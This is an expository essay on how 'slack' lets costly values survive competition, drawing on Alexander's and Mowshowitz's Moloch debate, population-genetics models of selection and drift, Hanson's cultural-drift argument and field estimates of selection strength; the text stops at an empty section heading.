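# Slack in Competitive Selection: Why Costly Values Can Survive Competition

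## What slack is, and the argument it answers

Slack is the room a competitor has to accept a disadvantage, or to depart from the winning strategy, and still survive. A farmer who grows a tomato that earns her little because she likes it has some slack, and so does a company that runs a laboratory with no product in sight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz brought this sense of the word into use. The idea belongs to a debate about whether competition eventually removes everything competitors care about apart from winning. Population genetics is relevant because it has exact results on how fast selection removes a trait, and economics is relevant because it precisely describes a market where no producer has slack.

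### The argument from competition

The best-known pessimistic case is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for a kind of trap in which each competitor gives up something of value for an edge, the others follow, and everyone ends up with the same rank as before and less of what they cared about. The essay gives fourteen examples, including arms races and cancer. In one, a few rats reach an uninhabited island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their descendants multiply until food is short. A sect of rats that gives up art and spends the time foraging then loses fewer of its members, and after some generations no rat makes art.

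The argument has four premises.

1. Competitors differ in what they value.
2. Some of these values lower fitness, which is the expected rate at which a competitor or trait leaves copies, grows or gains resources relative to others. An hour spent on art is an hour not spent foraging.
3. Winners grow. Fitter competitors multiply, buy up the rest or attract imitators, so their way of doing things takes a rising share of the whole.
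4. Time is long, and the contest does not stop.

Values that lower fitness therefore shrink towards nothing, whatever the competitors themselves would have preferred.

The second premise applies more widely than the example of the rats suggests. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (Mowshowitz, 2019) restates it to say that a process that optimises for one thing and is indifferent to another will by default work against the second if the second uses up resources, as almost anything worth having does. Art can therefore disappear even if no competitor dislikes it.

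The argument threatens only values that don't help their holder win. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Moloch* (2014), one reader insisted that in intense competition, spending any resource on something other than fitness makes its owner more likely to lose. Armstrong replied with the example of political parties. If the mix that wins the most votes is 80% fluff and 20% substance, competition pushes parties towards that mix, and the substance stays. His point is fair, but this substance helps parties win votes, so the second premise does not cover it.

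Alexander gives four reasons why the world does not yet look like the rats' island. The first is excess resources. A population that has not yet grown to its limits can survive despite waste, and he calls the present age the "dream time", a phrase from the economist Robin Hanson. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so beyond some point more cruelty stops being profitable. The third is that competition may happen to serve people. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please drinkers to sell its coffee and offer tolerable jobs to hire workers. The fourth is coordination, in which the participants agree on rules and punish whoever breaks them.

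He thinks only coordination could restrain competition permanently. New ways of making people, or copies of people, would use up the surplus. Technology would lift the physical limits. A pesticide that drinkers cannot detect would break the link between selling coffee and pleasing them. Mowshowitz calls the list of four brakes incomplete, and it conspicuously omits the strength of selection, which might be too weak or too noisy to eliminate costly values.

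### Mowshowitz's reply

*Perfect Competition* (2019) replies that perfect competition would destroy all value except whatever the competition is about. Other value still exists, so competition is imperfect.

Mowshowitz supports the middle step by going through Alexander's examples. Coffee is not full of poison. Most cells are not cancerous, and most people die of something other than cancer. Military budgets mostly settle at a modest share of the economy, farmers never entirely replaced foragers, and people in Malthusian conditions (where population has grown until there is barely enough to eat) usually had lives outside work.

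In economics, "perfect competition" means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical goods and production costs, free entry and exit, full information, costless transport and no restrictions on trade. These conditions force the price down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Producers then earn no economic profit, meaning they earn only what their labour and capital would earn elsewhere. *Perfect Competition* adds that they have no freedom of action, since anyone who departs from the best short-term strategy loses money and has no cushion to absorb the loss. If any of the conditions fails, the price may stay above marginal cost.

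Real markets fail most of the conditions for perfect competition. When Mowshowitz searched for an example of it, the top result was farmers' markets. His *Imperfect Competition* (2019) lists about ten ways in which a farmers' market falls short. For example, cider varies from batch to batch, and shoppers cannot know in advance who will bring what. A farmer who loves extra sharp cheddar will also make it even when something else would earn more, so a small costly value survives in an ordinary market. Supermarkets come closer to perfect competition, yet he found the same packet of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three shops a few blocks apart. He also notes that people used to buy most of their food in markets like the farmers' market and now buy it in supermarkets. That shift supports Alexander's argument, because it has narrowed the margin in which costly values can survive, though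 the margin still exists.

A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that "value" in these posts means something like monopoly rents, the extra income a seller earns because it lacks rivals. If competition drives the price of food down to cost, people still eat, and they eat more cheaply. Long is right about the consumers. Mowshowitz answered that inefficiency makes room for kinds of value and production that an efficient market would wipe out. That answer works for the cheddar, but the objection exposes a gap in his first premise. An owner in a perfectly competitive trade makes no economic profit but still earns an ordinary wage, and can spend it on art or accept a lower one for the pleasure of making cheese. No profit implies no value only if wages also fall to bare subsistence. *Perfect Competition* reaches that result only for a world in which every market is perfectly competitive and labour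 can never run short. Alexander's rats meet the condition because they breed until the food runs out, but a textbook market for wheat does not meet it.

Value may remain today only because its decline has not finished. When a reader under Armstrong's post asked why anything good was still here, another answered that Moloch is slow and humanity is young. Mowshowitz argues that the decline tends to break down before it finishes. When conditions become so bad that people can act only selfishly and for the short term, they stop investing in children, maintenance and shared norms. Then a new threat arrives, the weakened order collapses, and competition starts again with more slack. He sees this pattern in the rise and fall of civilisations and companies. His account is a sketch without measurements, and it makes the survival of value depend on repeated shocks.

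He concedes that shocks might stop coming in a static, technologically advanced future close to its permanent equilibrium, and that the danger would then be much stronger. He calls this a huge problem, but a different one from the one he is addressing. *Moloch Hasn't Won* also concedes that the argument that the worst has not happened yet would be no defence against an artificial general intelligence or some other very strong optimising process. His case is about the present and the near future, and his view of the very long run is close to Alexander's.

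### How fast a cost removes a value

Whether competition will eventually eliminate a value that survives today depends partly on rates, which population genetics offers a way to calculate. Biologists express a difference in fitness as a selection coefficient, s, the proportional advantage or disadvantage a trait gives per generation. The course notes *Lecture 7* set the fitness of the fittest type at 1 and that of a less fit type at 1 − s, while *Models of Selection*, another set of notes, measures the difference from any chosen reference type. With s = 0.01, a disadvantaged type leaves 99 offspring for every 100 its rivals leave.

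A costly value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, even though pursuing it lowers the agent's fitness. How much it lowers fitness depends on the surroundings. Making art doesn't lower the rats' fitness while food is so plentiful that foraging more wouldn't help them raise more young.

Let p be the share of a population that holds a costly value, and q = 1 − p the share that does not. Suppose offspring take after a single parent, and let holders have fitness 1 − s and everyone else 1. The average fitness is then 1 − sp, and the shares in the next generation are

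p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)  and  q′ = q / (1 − sp).

Dividing one by the other removes the awkward denominator:

p′/q′ = (1 − s) × p/q.

The ratio p/q is the odds of the trait, so each generation multiplies the odds by (1 − s). *Selection Notes 2*, from a population genetics course, has the same step for a trait with an advantage, where the factor is (1 + s). After t generations the odds are the starting odds times (1 − s)^t, and solving for t gives

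t = ln(starting odds / final odds) / −ln(1 − s),

which for small s is close to ln(starting odds / final odds) divided by s.

If half the population holds a value, the odds of holding it are 1. When only 1% holds it, the odds are 1 to 99. The time this decline takes depends on the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6, and on how large a competitive disadvantage the value imposes.

| Cost per generation (s) | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% |
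|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| one in a million | about 4.6 million |

The lecture notes *One-Locus Selection Models* provide a check on this. A type with a 1% advantage takes 924 generations to rise from 1% to 99% of the population, and reaches 50% after 462. At 25 years per human generation, a type with a 1% disadvantage would take over 11,000 years to fall from 99% to 50%, and a type with a disadvantage of one in a million would take about 115 million years.

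The same arithmetic applies to anything that grows in proportion to its size. Suppose two groups of investors start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its returns and grows at 5% a year, while the other gives some away and grows at 4%. After about 480 years, the generous group holds 1% of their combined wealth.

For most of those years, though, the generous investors are getting richer. The formula tracks shares, and a shrinking share of a growing total can be an increasing amount. Excess resources, Alexander's first brake, therefore don't stop the odds from falling if rivals really do grow faster, but they do keep the holders of a costly value alive and even thriving while there is room to expand. Once the total stops growing, as it already has on the rats' island, a falling share means falling numbers.

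The formula also shows that a value's survival so far is weak evidence that it will last. With a 1% competitive disadvantage, a value that began at 50% of the population is still at 27% after a hundred generations. An observer at that point could easily think the value was safe when it was slowly disappearing.

A costly value might survive longer for three reasons. Its cost may be very low, and at s = 0 the odds do not change at all. Conditions may also change, so that the cost disappears or becomes an advantage before the value has declined far. Finally, the formula gives only the expected path. In a finite population, chance moves the shares up and down every generation, and enough chance can outweigh the effect of a small s.

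The formula also assumes that the value's holders face a fitter competitor. If none lives where they do, the odds cannot fall. The same is true if everyone in a population holds the value and nobody produces a variant without it. A commenter under Armstrong's post hoped that such a competitor would be slow to appear. In his view, evolution tends to produce creatures that pursue proxies for reproduction, such as status, long life or food, and it may take millions of years, or vastly longer, to produce by chance one that simply maximises copies of itself.

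Lastly, the factor (1 − s) applies only while winners can turn each advantage into a larger share. A law, treaty or border may cap their gains, and the odds stop falling once winners reach the cap.

### Survival and discovery

Mowshowitz defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, which is broader than the definition needed here. *Another Look at 'Slack'*, a short version of a philosophy article, defends this definition by distinguishing constraints that exist from constraints that bind. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to the rich, but it does not affect what they do, because they have houses. On this account, there are three ways to escape a constraint: it goes away, a person acquires resources that act as a buffer, or a person finds a way around it. For a competitor, the constraint is elimination, and slack comes in degrees because a competitor can be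 closer to elimination or further from it.

Removing a constraint can also leave people with less slack, according to *Another Look at 'Slack'*, since they may then have to use the new option to compete. This explains why Alexander worries about his second brake. Because everyone needs sleep, nobody falls behind by sleeping. A drug that removed that need would free workers from a limit, but it would also expose them to competition from rivals who take it.

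Writers on slack make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that slack lets costly values survive. The second, which is the main subject of Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020), is that slack helps competitors discover better designs. Alexander imagines animals that can evolve a useful eye only through intermediate parts that are useless and use up resources, so intense competition would eliminate them. He draws a parallel with academic research. If a researcher is reviewed every year and spends one year on the first third of something important, she will lose her job to colleagues with five fashionable papers, whereas tenure would protect her unfinished work. He argues that too little competition is no better, because a superior design then has no way to spread, and that the best results lie somewhere between total competition and none.

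Evidence that slack helps discovery is not necessarily evidence that it lets costly values survive. The researcher's lean years are an investment that later helps her compete with her rivals. The farmer makes his cheddar even though it never helps him compete.

The discovery claim can work against the survival claim. In Alexander's account of the Japanese car industry, which he offers as an amateur's understanding of the history, tariffs sheltered Toyota and other firms while they worked out a more efficient way to build cars. They then exported the results, and American firms had to adopt similar methods or keep losing customers. If protected firms use their protection to become stronger competitors, slack in some places may reduce slack elsewhere.

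How people use slack depends on what they want. A commenter on *Studies On Slack* gave the example of a selfish scientist who, given unbreakable tenure, would play video games. Only a scientist who already cares about the work for its own sake would use the slack to make discoveries, so in a case like this the claim that slack leads to discoveries depends on a costly value having survived.

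## Chance and population size: when selection is too weak to act

The share of a population that holds a value changes even when the value doesn't put its holders at a disadvantage, because some competitors do well and others badly for reasons unrelated to their values. Geneticists call this change drift. Where drift is strong enough, a costly value can survive or even spread.

### Drift step by step

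*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) starts from the Wright–Fisher population, the standard model of drift. The population has a fixed number of individuals, N, and no selection. Each member of a new generation inherits its traits from a parent drawn at random from the previous one. Some parents have several offspring and others have none. The number of offspring per parent averages 1, with a variance of about 1.

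Suppose that 50 of 100 individuals hold a value, and each member of the next generation takes after one of the 100 at random. This is like tossing a fair coin 100 times, so the share of holders will usually land between 45% and 55%. The following generation starts from that new share, and nothing pulls it back towards 50%. The share keeps changing at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays because only one type is left to copy. With 10,000 individuals, the typical step is only half a percentage point. Deffner and colleagues simulated populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for a hundred generations. The small populations soon drifted far apart, while the large ones fluctuated much less. Drift is slower in larger populations, but given enough time even a very large one ends up with one type.

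Now suppose one type has a reproductive disadvantage of 1% (s = 0.01). In one generation this lowers its share from 50% by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the typical random step in a population of 100 (N = 100) is twenty times as large. But selection pushes the same way every generation, while random steps partly cancel. Over t generations, the effect of selection therefore grows in proportion to t, and the random movement only in proportion to the square root of t. Leaving out constants, selection overtakes chance after about 1/(Ns²) generations. However, drift removes one of the types after a number of generations of the order of N. Selection therefore prevails only if 1/(Ns²) is well below N, so Ns must be well above 1.

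### Why the head count misleads

The N that matters here is rarely the number of individuals alive. Geneticists use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised Wright–Fisher population that would show as much drift as the real one. For a population of constant size, Deffner and colleagues give

Ne = (N − 1) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If a few individuals leave most of the offspring and the variance is 10, a thousand animals drift like a hundred.

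Past crashes also lower Ne. In an example from the same paper, a population of 1,000 fell to 10 for one generation, ten generations ago, and then recovered. Its effective size is the harmonic mean of the ten generations' sizes, 10 / (9/1,000 + 1/10), or about 92. The result is so low because small values dominate a harmonic mean. Past crashes may also explain why geneticists estimate an Ne of only about 10,000 for humans, when nearly 8 billion were alive. Ne can also exceed the head count (N) if offspring are distributed more evenly among parents than they would be by chance. Among wild species, the ratio of Ne to N ranges from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito.

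### Kimura's formula

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a single new variant eventually spreads to the whole population, an outcome called fixation. James and Jain (2016), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, use the form for asexual organisms with one copy of each gene. Humans and most animals have two copies, so N individuals carry 2N of them. If Ne equals N, the probability is

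u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

Here s is the effect of one copy on fitness, positive for an advantage and negative for a cost. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies is then equally likely to be the one that takes over. Dividing u by this neutral value shows how much selection alters the odds. For small s the result is

4Ne·s / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)),

which depends only on the product of Ne and s. The same mutation can therefore be practically neutral in one species and hopeless in another. The table follows a mutation that costs its carriers 1 part in 100,000.

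| Ne | 4Ne × cost | Fixation rate compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 81% |
| 25,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | practically zero |

This gives the usual rule that selection is ineffective when the size of s is well below 1/(4Ne). For an Ne of 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 40,000. Whether real traits reduce fitness by so little has to be measured.

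The formula also applies when everybody holds a costly value and a variant without it appears. If dropping the value gives a 0.001% advantage and Ne is 10,000, the variant takes over only 21% more often than a neutral one would. Even with a 1% advantage, a new variant in a large population has only about a 2% chance of taking over, and otherwise dies out while still rare. These early extinctions delay the loss of a costly value but do not prevent it if new variants keep appearing.

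With an Ne of 10,000, drift takes a neutral trait from 50% of the population to either everyone or no one in about 28,000 generations on average. If a value lowers reproductive success by one part in a million, drift would therefore spread it to everyone or eliminate it long before the 4.6 million generations that selection alone would need to make it rare. If the reduction is 0.1%, selection needs only 4,600 generations and would make the value rare before drift decided the outcome.

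### The drift barrier

Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory on this dependence in the 1970s. Kimura had argued that most DNA changes that spread through a species do not affect fitness. Ohta added a large class of slightly harmful mutations that selection removes from large populations but that behave as if neutral in small ones. Species with a small Ne should therefore collect minor defects that species with a large Ne avoid.

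The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch applied the idea to the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA, and in 1937 Alfred Sturtevant asked why it had not reduced the rate to zero. Lynch's answer is that each improvement raises fitness by less than the last, until the rate reaches the drift barrier, where a further improvement is too small for selection to overcome drift. Suppose that every harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1%. Halving the rate from one per generation then raises fitness by about 0.5%, while halving it from one per thousand generations raises fitness by about 0.0005%. In a species with an Ne of 10,000, the second gain is below the threshold of 0.0025%.

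In sexual species, selection against a gene that raises the mutation rate is especially weak. Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, explain that most of the harmful mutations the gene causes lie on other chromosomes. Inheritance soon separates these mutations from the gene, so the gene's disadvantage amounts to about one generation's worth of damage.

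The theory can be tested on mutation rates, which are not values but can be measured. It predicts that rates should fall as Ne rises, and broadly they do. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* (2023) reports that rates per DNA letter per generation range over three orders of magnitude and fall as Ne rises within every major group of organisms. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern for small insertions and deletions of DNA in 14 species. Humans have two to four times as many new mutations per letter per generation as mice, whose Ne is about ten times larger. Beichman and colleagues also cite a survey of 68 vertebrate species in which rates fell as Ne rose. They add that baleen whales have a mutation rate close to the human one, as their small Ne would predict,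 even though some live for 200 years and might be expected to have unusually good DNA repair and a low rate.

An experiment gives more mixed support. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022) kept populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for 1,000 days, regularly moving a small sample of each to fresh food. Smaller samples meant a smaller Ne. Normal bacteria moved daily showed no significant rise in their rate of single-letter mutations at an Ne of about 2.5 billion. The rate rose 1.3-fold at 7.5 million and 1.5-fold at 1,300. But the smallest populations probably also went through several times as many generations, because a population cut to a ten-millionth needs about 23 doublings to recover, while one cut to a tenth needs about three. The largest rise, about 120-fold, came in populations that waited ten days for fresh food. Those that waited a hundred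 days presumably had a smaller Ne, yet their rates rose little or not at all. Wei and colleagues concede that the drift barrier cannot fully explain this, and suggest that genes raising the mutation rate spread along with the useful mutations they had produced.

The most direct challenge comes from yeast. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, reasoned that if selection had already lowered the mutation rate as far as it could, random damage to the genome should nearly always raise it. They removed a DNA repair gene to speed up the damage, then grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations. They cut each line back to a single cell 80 times, which lowered the effective population size to about 10, so selection had little effect. They restored the repair gene before measuring mutation rates. Of the 44 lines in the final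 comparison, 19 had significantly higher mutation rates than their ancestor and 13 had significantly lower ones, including ten whose rates had fallen by at least half.

Liu and Zhang also estimated where the barrier should lie in nine species. Five of the species appear below, with rates in mutations per generation across the part of the genome where mutations affect fitness.

| Species | Ne | Estimated barrier | Observed rate | Observed ÷ barrier |
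|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | about 130 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | about 3,400 |
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | about 2,100 |

The estimated barrier depends on several uncertain assumptions, so the breeding experiment is better evidence than the table. A third test supports the experiment's result. Mutation rates vary among natural yeast strains at least 540 times less than they would without selection on the trait, and Liu and Zhang found signs of selection against lower rates as well as higher ones. They conclude that a very low rate has some disadvantage. Accurate copying may use time and energy, or a gene that raises the mutation rate may also have a useful function. Deleting one such gene, *PSP2*, cut the rate by 42% but also slowed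 growth in a similar medium.

Mutation rates could fall as Ne rises and still lie well above the barrier, so the two bodies of evidence are compatible. Why the rates fall is still an open question. Liu and Zhang suggest that accuracy may have smaller drawbacks in species with a large Ne. Mice, for instance, have fewer cell divisions per generation than humans do. But biologists have little direct evidence of such drawbacks. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, find well-supported cases only in RNA viruses. They call the drift barrier the dominant theory and say it has wide support, but stress that much of the variation between species remains unexplained and that other differences between species are hard to rule out as causes.

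de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, draw a line between the broad pattern and the finer one. The drift barrier fits the large gap between single-celled organisms and vertebrates. Whether it explains differences among vertebrates, or among mammals, is less clear to them, partly because Ne varies much less within these groups. Nearly all animals have rates between about one in a billion and one in a hundred million per letter per generation. One possible reason is that species with a small Ne also tend to live longer. If a faulty repair gene adds mutations every year, it does more harm per generation in a long-lived species, which would offset the stronger drift.

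Neither side disputes Kimura's formula, but they explain the same fact differently, and the difference matters for slack. If Lynch is right, a defect persists in a species because removing it would bring too small a gain for selection to act on. If Liu and Zhang are right about yeast, its mutation rate is a drawback that comes with something that helps it compete, and selection keeps the rate where it is.

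### Cultures, firms and states

Mice number in the millions, but an industry may have ten firms and the world has about two hundred states. When each competitor carries one copy of a trait, chance outweighs selection if the trait's disadvantage is below roughly 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. If ten firms drifted like ten organisms, a trait with a disadvantage of several per cent per generation would be close to neutral.

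They may drift much less than that, because Ne also depends on how much luck varies between them. Take ten firms of equal size. If chance makes each one double or collapse in a typical period, the variance in growth is 1, Ne is 9, and the threshold is nearly 6%. If chance moves their yearly growth rates by only about 3 percentage points, the variance is 0.0009 and Ne is 10,000 when time is counted in years. Selection would then begin to matter at a disadvantage of 1 part in 20,000 a year, though only over thousands of years. A large organisation averages out the luck of its many members and customers, so strong drift would have to come from things that affect the whole organisation, such as wars, lawsuits and bad leaders.

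Deffner and colleagues modelled traits that people learn from one another instead of inheriting. If everyone learns from the same R role models in each generation, Ne equals R. When a thousand people all copy the same ten, their traits drift as they would in a population of ten, and if they all copy one person, Ne is 1. Networks with a few very well-connected members also lower Ne, while networks of tight local clusters tend to raise it above the actual number of people. Each trait has its own Ne, so a society's religion could have a much smaller Ne than its recipes.

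These models leave out the copying of successful competitors. When firms copy their most profitable rival, a practice that gives a small advantage can spread through an industry without any firm going bankrupt, which strengthens selection on that practice. But if firms cannot tell which of the rival's practices produced the profit, they will copy useless ones too, and these will spread by luck, which can hinder selection.

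*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* raises another difficulty. Genetic models usually assume that population size stays constant whichever traits spread, but cultural traits such as agriculture, medicine and contraception change how many people there are, and so can change the strength of drift. The analogy still supports the general claim that a small difference in success may matter little when there are few competitors and chance events affect each one as a whole. Kimura's exact thresholds can't be applied without measurements of Ne, which nobody has for firms or states.

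### Drift also loses what it shields

Where drift overwhelms selection, a costly value has about the same chance of surviving as a neutral one, but that chance may be low. A neutral trait held by 10% of a population has a 10% chance of eventually reaching everyone and a 90% chance of disappearing. A new trait with a single holder nearly always disappears. Averaged over many populations, a neutral trait's share stays the same because the few populations where it spreads to everyone balance the many that lose it, but any single population will probably lose a trait that starts out rare.

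In a small population, a value is thus less likely to be removed because of its cost but more likely to be lost by chance. Drift is slow in a large population, so a value with no cost can last a very long time, but selection can act on even a very small cost. New variants can replace those that are lost. Deffner and colleagues calculate that, with one new idea for every ten acts of learning, a population with an Ne of 500 would hold about 223 variants of a trait at once, and one with an Ne of 92 about 41. This maintains the number of variants without preserving any particular one. To preserve a particular value, its holders would need to pass it on accurately and in some way that didn't depend on luck.

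### Hanson's "cultural drift"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern societies have too little selection. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay adapted only if there is enough variety and selection among them to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in the cultures themselves. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those that went wrong. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into one that elites share worldwide. With peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in under twenty years, and activists change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

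The argument concerns shared norms that individuals find hard to change alone, such as those about marriage and status. Hanson accepts that technology and business practice still improve quickly, because firms can vary them separately. His main example of a norm gone wrong is low fertility. He expects world population to peak and then fall, and innovation to stop. He also expects insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose population doubles every twenty years, to dominate within a few centuries.

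"Drift" here can mean a random walk away from norms that used to work, which resembles genetic drift. It can also mean a predictable return to older human inclinations, such as a taste for leisure and travel, once the pressure that suppressed them is gone. The second process has a direction, so Kimura's formula does not describe it. Deffner and colleagues' result on role models lends some support to the random walk, since a world that copies one small elite would have a low Ne for whatever it copies. Hanson does not estimate either process, and his examples, which include rising mental illness and overspending on education, could have many other causes.

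*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks for whom cultural drift is a problem, since selection is working as it should if a fitter culture replaces a less fit one. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that a successor would discard. This is a fair answer, but it means that he is defending costly values. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with him, points out that this is circular, because people want to keep parts of their culture in defiance of selection, and on Hanson's account that wish helps make the culture unfit. Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that lineages which neglect survival disappear, along with whatever else they cared about.

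*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that innovation will collapse. It cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who argue that universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry about a population of 100,000, but not about one of several billion. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but doubts that it will arrive within the fifty to a hundred years he thinks are left. The essay considers this too pessimistic. Hanson's October 2026 post, "Directed Culture Trials", warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

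His forecast about the Amish does not fit well with his claim that selection has become weak. A group that doubles every twenty years while the rest of the population stays the same size has a very large advantage by the standards of population genetics. The Amish have had little effect on the world so far because they started as a small group. Half a million people growing at that rate would number 8 billion in about 280 years. But the forecast depends on children keeping their parents' way of life, and one commenter on the 2024 talk expects growing Amish communities to produce liberal offshoots. If half the members left in every twenty-year period, the group would not grow.

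## How strong selection is when biologists measure it

With an effective population size of 10,000, drift outweighs selection on a trait that lowers its holder's fitness by less than about 1 part in 40,000. Whether ordinary traits have effects that small has to be measured, and biologists have measured selection thousands of times in wild plants and animals. Most of these measurements are of physical traits or the timing of breeding. *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations* (Kingsolver and Diamond, 2011) compiled 4,651 estimates, of which about 1% deal with behaviour or physiology and none with values. But the estimates show how strong selection usually is on heritable traits that vary.

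### The selection gradient

Most of these studies use a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. A biologist measures a trait in many members of a wild population and counts each one's offspring, or records whether it survived or mated. Dividing each result by the population's average gives relative fitness, w, which averages 1. The biologist then plots relative fitness against the trait, z, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the selection gradient:

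β = cov(w, z) / var(z).

Multiplying the selection gradient β by the trait's standard deviation gives the standardised gradient, which lets biologists compare selection on traits as different as beaks and flowers. A standardised gradient of 0.16 means that an animal one standard deviation above the mean leaves about 16% more offspring than the average animal. When a study covers several traits, multiple regression estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Otherwise selection for large bodies could look like selection for long legs, because larger animals tend to have longer legs.

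The next generation inherits only part of the difference. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. For a single trait, the mean moves each generation by

h² × standardised gradient,

counted in standard deviations. Heritability in the wild averages about 0.3, so a gradient of 0.16 moves the mean by 0.048 standard deviations. That sounds like very little, but after 21 generations the mean has moved by a whole standard deviation, and the average animal stands where only the top sixth of the population used to be.

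### Two surveys, two verdicts

Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, gathered more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species. The median gradient, ignoring sign, was 0.16, and small values were the most common. They concluded that strong directional selection, which pushes a trait one way, was rare. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, considered a similar figure from the same review, 0.13, fairly strong. At that rate, a perfectly heritable trait would move by 13 standard deviations in 100 generations.

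The two papers had no common standard for "strong". Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004) proposed one in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*. They multiplied the slope by the trait's mean instead of its standard deviation, which gives the percentage change in fitness for each 1% change in the trait. This value is exactly 1 for fitness itself, so it can serve as a benchmark. They found only 38 studies that reported enough information. The median estimate was 0.54, so selection on a typical trait was 54% as strong as selection on fitness itself. A quarter of the estimates exceeded 1.34.

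These conclusions differ mainly because the two scales measure different things. If a trait varies by about 10% around its mean, a value of 0.54 on Hereford's scale is a standardised gradient of only 0.054. A large departure from the mean would greatly reduce fitness, but real animals differ so little that selection among them is weak. Hereford's scale therefore comes closer to measuring how much fitness is lost by departing from a winning strategy. The standardised gradient measures how fast selection acts on the departures that already exist.

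In their 2012 review *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues objected that the largest values on Hereford's scale come from traits that vary little, with no obvious biological reason for the pattern. They attributed values above 1 to statistical error. Hereford and his co-authors had allowed for such values where fitness changes abruptly, for instance at a size below which animals die, but that can hardly be the case for a quarter of all traits.

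Hereford and colleagues thought their own figure could not hold for every trait, because they could not see how a population would sustain the combined loss of fitness. The average study in their sample covered 3.5 traits, and an organism has far more. Even with a standardised gradient of 0.06, their lowest estimate of the median, they calculated that selection on each trait reduces average fitness by 11%. If 50 traits each had this effect and the losses multiplied, the average animal would have 0.3% of the fitness of one that was ideal in all 50.

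### Why the estimates run high

Part of the excess comes from ignoring the signs of the estimates. If a trait has no effect on fitness, sampling error scatters its estimates on both sides of zero, but their absolute values average more than zero. Hereford and colleagues corrected for this where studies reported standard errors, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

Small samples can also inflate published estimates of selection. Most of the studies in the 2001 review had fewer than 135 individuals. A study needs roughly 540 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12 between a trait and fitness, which is about the average that Hersch and Phillips used. A small study will therefore find a significant result mostly when chance has exaggerated the effect, and if researchers don't publish their other results, the published estimates will be too high on average. Hersch and Phillips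 simulated this and found that it could explain why larger studies report weaker selection. Hereford and colleagues were less sure, because most of their estimates came from studies of many traits or populations, where publication doesn't depend on any single result.

About 98% of estimates also use one component of fitness, such as survival over a season or number of eggs, in place of lifetime reproduction. How much this matters depends on how strongly the component affects population growth. In birds, a 10% rise in fecundity raises population growth by only about 2.5%, so Hereford and colleagues multiplied their median for fecundity, 0.23, by 0.25 and got 0.06. The same adjustment lowers the median for survival from 0.57 to about 0.34. However, the few direct measurements suggest that selection on total fitness is stronger than selection on single components. In Kingsolver and Diamond's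 data, the 57 estimates based on something close to total fitness had a median standardised gradient of 0.26, higher than for survival, fecundity or mating success alone.

The environment can produce a selection gradient for a trait that has no effect on fitness. An animal on a rich territory grows large and raises many young, so size and fitness are correlated even if size itself contributes nothing. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) describes a wild rodent population in which the usual method gave the wrong direction of selection. Heavier animals had higher fitness, but genetic analysis showed that selection was making the population lighter.

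Later work has mostly lowered the estimates. According to Calsbeek and McPeek (2016), Michael Morrissey explicitly modelled sampling error in a reanalysis and found that selection was weaker on average and less variable than earlier reviews had suggested.

### Whether selection keeps changing direction

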